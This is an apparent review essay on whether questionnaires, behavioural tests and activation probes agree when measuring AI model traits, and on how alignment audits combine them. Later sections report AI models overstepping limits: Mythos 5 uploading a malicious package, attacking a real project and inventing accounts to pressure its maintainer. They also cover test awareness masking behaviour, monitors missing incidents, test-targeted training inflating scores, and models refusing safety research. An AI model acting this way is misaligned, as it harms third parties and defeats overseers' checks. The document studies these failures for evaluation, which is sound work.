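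This pattern could arise if a model tends to give higher numbers in some conversations than in others, or if it rates the mood of the conversation instead of its own state. The researchers also asked the models how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed. The models' self-ratings had associations of 0.27 to 0.38 with their ratings of the user, and of 0.31 to 0.44 with their ratings of "the assistant", which presumably means the model itself. For focus, self-ratings were more strongly associated with ratings of the user than with ratings of the assistant.

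Larger models' ratings distinguished the four states better, but they did not become more specific to the matching probes or follow the earlier state more closely. The comparison used three Llama and four Gemma models, all small by current standards. Martorell and Bianchi cite Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which compared sentiment ratings with emotion probes in frontier models. The correlations were at most moderate, and Anthropic read the probes only after the question.

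Emotional states also differ from values such as honesty, because they should change from turn to turn while values should last. A model asked about its honesty might answer accurately from what it learned in training about how it behaves, even if its answer doesn't follow the activations of its last reply. The experiment also used a single wording for each state, did not let models reason before answering, and compared conversations within each model. It gives good reason to distrust a small model's numerical rating of its current state, but does not show whether self-ratings could rank different models by honesty.

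### Steering questionnaire answers

Martorell and Bianchi got larger effects by steering models along a probe during the conversation and the question. The rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 cases, and the average change between opposite directions was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. In two of the Llama models, they also steered along 20 random directions. Steering along the probe changed the rating more than any of the 20 did in only four of eight comparisons, so disturbing a model's activations in a random direction can sometimes change its ratings as much.

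Results for the Big Five depend heavily on the kind of test. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then gave the model descriptions of these characters and looked for directions in its activations that predicted the characters' questionnaire scores.

To test the extraversion direction, the researchers showed the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. Steering moved its choices from introverted to extraverted statements. Half of the ten statements came from the questionnaire that had supplied the scores, so the test was close to the training material. Adding a description of an extraverted character to the prompt completely removed the effect of steering. The researchers also read through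 open-ended answers and saw little change, but they did not score them.

*PERSONA* reports that Big Five scores rose almost linearly with steering strength, with correlations above 0.9 for most traits. Instead of using self-reports, which they expected to diverge from behaviour, the researchers rewrote the questionnaire's items as scenarios and had GPT-4.1-mini score the model's replies. The result therefore shows that steering changes how a model writes about a situation, but not that it would change the model's description of itself by the same amount.

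The same study found that its Big Five directions were roughly at right angles to one another, which would help keep the traits separate. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that other researchers found such directions to be dependent on one another. If they are, steering a model to be more agreeable could also raise its extraversion score.

### Steering choices

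In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested whether steering changes what a model does with money. They built an altruism direction in Qwen 2.5 7B from its replies to 50 moral dilemmas, then had the model play six games. In one, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it.

They also measured altruism without steering, by telling the model to be generous or selfish. Instructions to be generous raised both its scores on the altruism direction and a judge's ratings of its replies, but instructions to be selfish gave much the same results as no instructions. *Neural Transparency* similarly found that activation scores followed the trait level requested in a system prompt. The requested level explained between 34 per cent (for hallucination) and 90 per cent of the variance in scores. Such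 results show that a probe detects an instruction, but not that it can identify the more generous of two models when neither has been told how to behave.

When steering was strong, how generous the model sounded no longer matched how generously it acted. In a game where the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay back, steering tripled the judge's ratings of altruism but raised the payment by only 50%. In another game, the model had to decide whether to trust someone who had betrayed it before. Stronger steering along a forgiveness direction led it to write more about rebuilding confidence, and the judge rated these replies as more forgiving, but the model sent the other player less money.

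In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) chose one feature for each Big Five trait in a model with 8 billion parameters. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The model then gave advice in realistic situations, choosing between options that reflected more or less of the trait. Strengthening the extraversion feature raised the share of extraverted choices from 45 to 66 per cent, and steering the model in the opposite direction lowered it to 40 per cent. The neuroticism feature also had a large effect, but the openness feature had almost none.

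These features would make poor probes. The agreeableness feature was active for 202 of 500 descriptions of agreeable reactions and 45 of 500 descriptions of disagreeable ones. Its activity is a fair sign of agreeableness, but its inactivity is only weak evidence against it, since the feature missed about 60 per cent of the agreeable reactions. The researchers had selected features partly for their effect on the model's output, and a feature that affects output may not be good at detecting the trait.

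A score needs to be accompanied by a count of usable answers. Steering with an ordinary difference-of-means direction raised the share of neurotic choices from 21 to 93 per cent, but only 14 per cent of the steered answers were coherent and followed the instructions.

### Moving answers and conduct separately

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering to questionnaires and behavioural tasks. In the tasks, the model decided how many cards to turn over and how far to pump up a balloon that might burst. The questionnaires were the Big Five Inventory, scored for the traits associated with risk-taking in people, and one that asks directly about willingness to take risks. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered the questionnaires and did the tasks in separate conversations.

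The researchers built directions from four sources and compared each with random directions. The table shows median effects, measured in standard deviations of the random directions' effects. An effect above 3.5 counts as clear.

| Source of the direction | Effect on questionnaires | Effect on tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Big Five profiles | 8.9 | 0.4 |
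| The model's own choices in a task | 1.8 | 42.1 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a task | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risk) | 6.2 |

Steering with directions made from descriptions of people changed the models' self-descriptions but had no clear effect on their task behaviour in any of 40 tests. Stronger steering did not produce a clear effect either. Directions made from the models' own choices changed task behaviour but had no clear effect on self-descriptions.

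Only the directions made from task instructions affected both answers and behaviour, and much of their effect on behaviour seems to come from the wording of those instructions. One instruction told the model to flip as many cards as possible, so the direction may partly represent "choose a large number". When the researchers removed a dozen such surface cues from the directions, 32 per cent of the effect on the tasks remained.

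The direction made from a model's choices is no better as a general measure of risk-taking. Its effect on the other task was only 7 per cent of its effect on the task it came from. A probe built from card choices might predict further card choices very well without predicting behaviour in a balloon task, let alone risks taken with a user's money.

The researchers combined a direction that changes a model's answers with one that changes its choices, and shifted answers and choices the same way in 91 per cent of cases. When they reversed one of the two directions, the model reported more risk-taking while taking fewer risks, or the opposite, in 77 per cent of cases. A model's behaviour can therefore change without a corresponding change in how it describes itself.

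Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the gap between self-report and behaviour lies in the model's internal representations. Their results support this for the directions they tested, but an untested direction might still affect both. Sun and Zhang, and Zhang and colleagues, did change choices through steering, but their results are compatible with those of Kocielnik and colleagues. The altruism direction came from replies to dilemmas about helping people, and the games were about giving money away. The Big Five features came from descriptions of reactions to situations, and the test was also about situations. Steering seems to work best when the test resembles the examples used to find the direction, so each direction partly reflects the method used to produce it.

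### Causal influence and natural differences

If changing a model's activations along a direction reliably changes both its questionnaire answers and its behaviour, then something along that direction influences both. But the direction may not explain why one model, or one conversation, naturally differs from another. Alcohol, for example, slows people's reactions, but it doesn't explain why some sober drivers react faster than others.

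The distinction is easy to see in an equation. Let a be a model's natural position along the direction and y its score on a task:

y = βa + u

Here u stands for everything else that affects the score. Steering by an amount s changes the score by βs. If a and u are unrelated, the share of natural variance that comes from the direction is

β² Var(a) / (β² Var(a) + Var(u))

Suppose a task score equals βa + u, where a is the activation along a direction and u is the combined effect of everything else, independent of a. Let β be 0.5, the standard deviation of a without steering be 0.2 and the variance of u be 0.99. The direction then contributes 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, or 1 per cent, of the total variance of 1. Steering that adds 4 units to a still raises the score by 2, which is two standard deviations. If the direction affects a questionnaire score in the same way and the two scores share no other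 cause, their correlation without steering is only 0.01.

The steering in this example is 20 times the natural standard deviation of a, which is more realistic than it may seem. In one of Martorell and Bianchi's experiments, steering moved the probe score over a reply by 9 to 16 times its usual standard deviation. Kocielnik and colleagues mostly used a dose of one standard deviation, though they added it at several layers.

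A better test of natural differences would hold the position along the direction at its average in every run and measure how much the variation in answers and conduct shrinks. In the example, the variation would shrink by 1 per cent. Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions from the models' activations, but they did so to test whether the effects of steering would survive rather than to explain unsteered differences. Removing directions can also damage a model's ability to answer. When they removed the surface cues from the activations, even unsteered questionnaire answers changed. The test would therefore need a comparison in which the researcher fixes the position along random directions.

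### What access to internal states implies

Martorell and Bianchi review several experiments suggesting that models can report on their internal states. Jack Lindsey added directions for particular concepts to the activations of frontier models and found that the models could sometimes detect them. Binder and co-authors found that a model predicts its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. Plunkett and co-authors found that models with suitable further training could report how much weight they gave to different attributes in a decision.

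Other work in the same review limits what can be concluded from these results. Lederman and Mahowald found that a model can detect a change in its internal state without identifying what changed. Singh and co-authors reproduced several apparent successes using classifiers that saw only the model's input. If a classifier can predict a model's report from that input alone, the report is not evidence that the model used any information about its internal state.

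Martorell and Bianchi cite a definition by which a report is introspective if the state it describes helps to cause it. Some of the ratings they changed by steering would meet this definition. To be a useful measure, a rating on a numbered scale would also have to rise in proportion to that state across the small differences that occur in ordinary use, and not rise with other states.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the self-rating hardly depended on the model's state before the question, which it was supposed to describe. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the model only during the reply before the rating, the probe score over that reply changed greatly, but the rating moved by at most 0.05 points on the ten-point scale. Steering from the question onwards had 68 to 104 per cent of the effect of steering throughout.

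Confidence ratings may differ from other ratings. According to Kumaran and co-authors, a model forms a representation of its confidence while it writes an answer and keeps it until someone asks how confident it is. A rating can therefore reflect an earlier state in at least this case, so researchers have to check each kind of rating separately.

### A study with all three methods

The closest study to a full comparison found so far is by Kocielnik and colleagues. It covers questionnaires, behaviour and activations in the same models, but it uses activations only to steer the models and does not score unsteered models with a probe. Sun and Zhang recorded activation scores and choices but no self-reports. Martorell and Bianchi compared ratings with probes but not with behaviour in a separate task.

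A study that filled the gap for honesty would need to measure at least two other traits, perhaps caution and agreeableness, to test discriminant validity. The questionnaire would have equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and the model would answer it in separate conversations. Each trait would need two different behavioural tasks, and the agreement between them would be the benchmark for the questionnaire and the probe.

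Activation scores need the most care. The examples used to build the probe should not come from the questionnaire or the tasks. The researcher should also apply the probe to different conversations from those used for the behavioural score. Otherwise, the probe and the judge may agree just because both respond to the same text.

Probe scores from different models also lack a common unit, which makes them hard to compare. One partial solution is to run the same honest and dishonest texts through every model and use the resulting scores to set each probe's zero and unit. This assumes that all the models process those texts in equivalent ways, which would need checking with a second set of texts.

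A study needs about 85 independent models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30 between two methods. All of the models would need public weights and should come from different families, but Zierahn and colleagues' large study included only 49 families. A cheaper complement is to train versions of one model on different proportions of honest and dishonest examples. The questionnaire, behaviour and activation scores should then all change with the proportion, although the result would apply only to differences created by that kind of training.

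With three sets of scores, the researcher could also check whether their correlations stay within the limit that a single factor imposes. If the questionnaire and behaviour scores correlated less than that limit allows, at least two of the measures would share something besides honesty. For example, the questionnaire and the probe might both respond to the way a model talks about honesty. Holding the activations' position along the probe's direction fixed could then show whether that position accounts for any of the agreement between the model's answers and behaviour seen without intervention.

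## What mixed methods mean for alignment audits

Alignment audits already combine self-reports, behavioural tests and activation readings, although nobody has shown that the three measure the same thing. Developers describe their audits in the system cards they publish with new models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own audits. In 2026 both had to explain why models under test had attacked real computer systems, and their methods led to conflicting explanations.

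### How auditors combine evidence

Auditors sometimes treat agreement between methods as reassuring. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a welfare assessment. According to a summary, *Model Welfare*, the assessors used interviews, task choices and emotion probes, and their confidence rose slightly because the model's stated preferences correlated with the probe readings. How much it should have risen depends on when they read the probes, since Martorell and Bianchi found much closer agreement when they read a probe after asking the question.

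Interview answers also depend on what the model has read. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 put its chance of being a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally) at 41 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for Mythos. When given access to the draft system card and internal documents, Opus 5 lowered its estimate to between 15 and 35 per cent. That is a drop of 6 to 26 points, so the 17-point difference between the two models means little unless both have read the same material.

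For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic combined activation readings and behaviour into one score for test awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The score cannot provide that estimate, because it rises whether awareness made the model behave better or worse.

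The most detailed combined audit, which Anthropic published in September 2026, followed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting), interrupted the transcript with questions, reran parts of it with edited evidence, and examined the activations.

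In its chain of thought, the model recognised a sign of the real internet at only 1 per cent of its actions. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. In reruns from just before the model committed to the plan, stronger evidence raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of runs either way. A tool that translates activations into sentences produced signs of a real environment at 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated.

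In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic now considers that claim too strong because it relied on the model's own statements about its beliefs. The September assessment concludes that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless. Anthropic treats the activation readings as weak support. The tool can produce false descriptions, and when it described the model as "building a justification for continuing", it may just have been describing the text the model was writing.

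Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This seems a poor reason, since experience with a measure does not make it valid, and Anthropic's first explanation went wrong by relying on the model's statements. Much of the case for the new explanation comes from changing the evidence and watching what the model did.

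No method, including self-reports, had warned Anthropic of misalignment this severe before release. The incidents led Anthropic to raise its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, according to its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

### An attack the model called harmful

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. Mythos 5, which had access to the open internet, had been attempting a challenge to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. The attack caused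 no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in simulation from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. They started with the kind of summary that replaces an agent's full history during long tasks, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. From each edited summary, they let the model resume its task for up to 50 turns while a simulator invented the results of its actions. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

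With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs, counting preparations as well as completed actions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

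This comparison is better controlled than most comparisons between questionnaires and tasks, because the model had the same information in both continuations and its answer could not influence its actions. But the researchers asked the model about harm and scope, not about what it would do next. The result therefore shows that the model's judgement did not control its conduct, but it does not show that the model would have predicted its conduct wrongly.

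The gap between answers and behaviour also depends on which question is asked. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

A direct question may make a model think about harm when the task does not. When models attacked, their reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The effect of a reminder can also fade quickly. In Anthropic's reruns of the PyPI incident, a message restating the limits of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of cases when the message was the last thing in the context, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The question may therefore measure what the model concludes when it considers harm, while the task measures what it does while pursuing a goal.

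Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they did not know enough about its training to check. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. This advice is sensible because Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for this claim. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such tools.

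The advice is harder to apply to GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI tested before release (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). In 89 per cent of its simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the limits of its task, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real target.

### Three ways to combine the results

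An auditor with three safety scores for each model could standardise and average them. Suppose model A scores 0, the average, on all three. Model B is 1.5 standard deviations above average on the questionnaire, 0.5 above on the probe and 2 below on behaviour. Both models average 0, although B behaves far worse.

For three standardised scores with an average correlation of r, the reliability of their average is

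3r / (1 + 2r)

This is 0.25 when r is 0.1 and 0.75 when r is 0.5. The lower figure is more realistic for self-reports and behaviour, since Contreras found an average correlation of 0.09 between models' self-reports and human ratings.

The formula treats everything specific to one method as error, but an auditor may care about exactly what is specific to behaviour. If every pair of methods correlates at r, the correlation between the average and the behavioural score is

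√((1 + 2r) / 3)

If standardised scores from a questionnaire, a behavioural test and activations all correlate with each other at r = 0.1, their average correlates with each score at only 0.63. An auditor who wanted to know how a model had behaved would lose much of the information in the behavioural score by using the average.

An average can also give some items more weight than others without anyone having chosen the weights. In their later position paper, Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts nearly six times as much in a simple average over questions. Similarly, an audit that averaged ten interview questions together with two tasks would mainly measure what the model says about itself.

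Two other rules are to flag a model if any method flags it, or only if all of them do. The table assumes that each useful method flags 70 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones, and that the methods err independently. In the last two columns, the questionnaire is useless because it flags 10 per cent of dangerous and safe models alike.

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Dangerous, useless questionnaire | Safe, useless questionnaire |
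|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 97% | 27% | 92% | 27% |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Either behaviour or probe | 91% | 19% | 91% | 19% |
| Both behaviour and probe | 49% | 1% | 49% | 1% |

Under the "any" rule, which raises a concern if any method indicates a problem, adding the useless questionnaire to the other two methods catches 1 per cent more of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 8 per cent more of the safe ones. Raising a concern only if the questionnaire also indicates a problem is much worse, because it cuts detection from 49 to 5 per cent. Requiring all three methods to indicate that a model is safe before release is equivalent to the "any" rule.

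In practice, methods do not err independently. If a dangerous model recognised half of all audits and then passed every part of them, the "any" rule would catch at most 49 per cent of such models instead of 97. Methods that read the same text can also fail together. Anthropic found that its new chain-of-thought monitors would have missed the PyPI incident, because the monitoring models accepted the first model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated.

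The "any" rule also produces more false alarms as an audit adds indicators. With 20 independent indicators that each flag 5 per cent of safe models, 64 per cent of safe models would trigger at least one. The rule works best as a first screen. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further incidents, a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents but no others as severe.

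An alarm from one method is a good reason to investigate, preferably with a different method. Requiring the methods to agree makes more sense before making a claim about causes, such as that a model knowingly lied. Averaging scores across methods is hard to justify until researchers have shown that the scores measure the same construct.

### One safety score from several tests

Even behavioural tests alone may not support a single score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal of harmless requests. The models answered directly and inside three scaffolds, including map-reduce, which splits a question into parts for several copies of a model to answer. The study scored 60,112 answers.

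The generalizability coefficient, which estimates the reliability of the combined safety score, was 0.251, but its 95 per cent interval ran from 0 to 0.879. The combined score could therefore be anywhere from completely unreliable to highly reliable, and six models are probably too few to tell. Gringras argues that a combined score this uncertain should not decide whether a developer releases a model, but acknowledges that the study does not prove that the true coefficient is zero.

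In a further experiment, Gringras gave five of the models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Measured safety was 19.6 percentage points higher without the options on the sycophancy questions, and 4.8 points higher on the bias questions. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences reflect both the format and the scoring.

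The map-reduce scaffold reduced measured safety by 7.3 points overall, largely because splitting the questions removed most of the answer options. But on the sycophancy questions, the scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so no single correction for the scaffold would be right for both models.

### When training targets one measure

Developers use test results to improve their models, which can break the link between the test and the trait. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) studied this using older Claude models. Training directly on cases like those in a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour to about zero on a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself, which is a different task from giving advice.

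In the factor model, training an AI model on a test can raise the test's intercept without raising the trait the test is meant to measure. Suppose a test score is 50 + 10ξ and a separate audit score is 40 + 10ξ, where ξ is the AI model's level of honesty. An old model with ξ = 1 scores 60 on the test and 50 on the audit. The developer trains one successor on cases like those in the test, which adds 20 to the test's intercept but leaves ξ at 1. A second successor gets broader training that raises ξ to 3.

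| Model | True level ξ | Test score | Separate audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 60 | 50 |
| Trained on cases like the test | 1 | 80 | 50 |
| Trained more broadly | 3 | 80 | 70 |

The test cannot distinguish the two successors. If developers train only some models on it, scores will also vary for reasons unrelated to honesty, which weakens their correlation with other measures. The same could happen to a questionnaire if a developer trains a model to describe itself as honest, or to a probe if the developer trains the model until the probe stops detecting deception.

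Test awareness creates a similar problem when auditors compare successive models. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at recognising the test.

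To test the second explanation, suppose that a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and that all the models attack equally often when they do not. Mythos 5's figures then imply an attack rate of about 61 per cent in unrecognised tests. For its overall rate to be 1 per cent, Opus 5 would have had to recognise more than 98 per cent of the tests. Some improvement in conduct therefore seems likely, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

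Anthropic has better evidence on biased reasoning. It found that adding more alignment training environments reduced such reasoning on a test kept out of training. Anthropic has also added tests modelled on the incidents to its pre-release audits. These tests will remain informative only if Anthropic does not train on similar cases or keeps other tests in reserve.

### Why a search for the worst case still needs valid measures

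Auditors might object that measurement invariance is the wrong standard for their work, because they are looking for the worst thing a model will do, not the typical score a personality researcher wants. If a model calls an attack harmful and then carries it out, the mismatch between its words and actions is an important finding, and it would be wrong to treat it as measurement error.

This objection is right for claims that something can happen. One attack on a real software project proves that Mythos 5 was capable of it and, under those conditions, willing to do it. No questionnaire result could overturn that finding, and the auditor can report it without knowing any loadings or intercepts.

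The auditor still can't describe the finding correctly without knowing what each method measures. Mythos 5's answers about harm conflicted with its actions, but for three other models the conflict almost disappeared when the question changed. An auditor who asked only the first question might have concluded that those models knowingly attacked real people, while asking only the second might have meant missing the problem. Auditors need the same care with an alarming activation reading that might only describe the model's text.

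Knowing the method matters even more when an audit finds no problem, because the result is reassuring only about the kinds of behaviour the audit could have found. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed cases of models sabotaging safety research, though some models often refused to help with it. This does not conflict with the attack in July, because reluctance to sabotage research and restraint in a hacking exercise may be different dispositions.

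Measurement invariance matters most when an audit compares models. Saying that a new model is safer than the last one, or that test awareness rose from 35 to 43 per cent, assumes that the measure worked the same way for both models. Searching harder for bad behaviour in one of them would break that assumption, even if the search was useful.

### The STONIC rules

In *STONIC*, a proposal from August 2026, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues set out rules for when a result from one method can support a claim about another. They gave the same 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open models, 15 of which had not been trained to follow instructions. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote their own answers. They later chose between their own answers and the prepared responses. The researchers also recorded the models' activations.

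The situations came from four collections. A claim across formats requires at least 80 per cent of the results to be usable in each collection. The effect must also remain significant after correction for multiple tests, have the same direction in at least three collections, and keep its direction when any one collection is left out. Missing answers are treated as missing, not as neutral.

Of the seventeen configurations that gave enough usable ratings and choices, ten met all the rules for a link between the two. The median configuration chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, counting tied ratings as half. The models also strongly preferred their own earlier answers. But no configuration met the rules for one value profile shared by ratings, choices and free answers.

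That last result is less informative than it looks because the main scoring method found a value in only 53.1 per cent of the free answers, so it had little chance of meeting the 80 per cent requirement. All 18 configurations with enough data for an estimate showed some match between the values in their ratings and those in their free answers, though the median effect was only 0.07. A weak shared profile therefore remains possible. Chetvergov and colleagues correctly claim only that the evidence does not support a shared profile.

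The rules would improve most audits, because they stop researchers from turning missing data into a score or generalising from one set of situations. But they don't test measurement invariance. The link between ratings and choices holds across situations within a model, so it doesn't show that ratings can identify which of two models cares more about a value. Both also concern imagined responses, not actions with consequences. And the activations reflected a decision more clearly after the model had made it than before, so agreement between activations and decisions may partly come from the probe detecting an answer the model had already given.

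### Reporting results that others can compare

Auditors should state the method with every claim. For example, they could report that in 500 simulated runs with cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target in 60 per cent, as classified by Opus 5. Shortening this to "Mythos 5 attacks 60 per cent of the time" would be misleading. The classifier should be named because Opus 5 also ran the simulations and was one of the models under test. Auditors should also report incomplete runs. Opus 4.8 delivered malicious code in 8 per cent of its runs, but it ran out of context in 153 of 200, so Järviniemi and colleagues warn that longer runs might have given a higher rate.

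Methods should stay fixed from one model to the next. When a test has to change, the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same model. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 30 per cent of cases on the old test and 45 per cent on a harder new one. If its successor misbehaves in 40 per cent of cases on the new test, its conduct has probably improved, since the comparable figure fell from 45 to 40. A chart of published figures would instead show misbehaviour rising from 30 to 40 per cent. The same precaution applies to judges and probes, which developers may update more often than the tests.

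Overlapping cases help auditors compare methods as well as models. An auditor can ask a model about the same situations that appear in the behavioural test, as the AISI and STONIC studies did. If the two methods then disagree, it can't be because one covered easier situations than the other.

Auditors should ask the questions and run the task in separate sessions, because answering questions about a policy can change whether a model follows it. For a general trait, they should ask the questions in a new conversation. For a judgement about a task in progress, AISI's design is better, because the questions and the task are in separate continuations of the same history, and neither contains the other's result.

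Audit interviews need balanced wording just as questionnaires do. An auditor who asks whether a target is real in some runs should ask whether it is simulated in others, and report both results. Forced-choice questions should present the options in both orders. All 18 STONIC configurations with enough data favoured one position, and the most biased chose option A about 66 per cent of the time.
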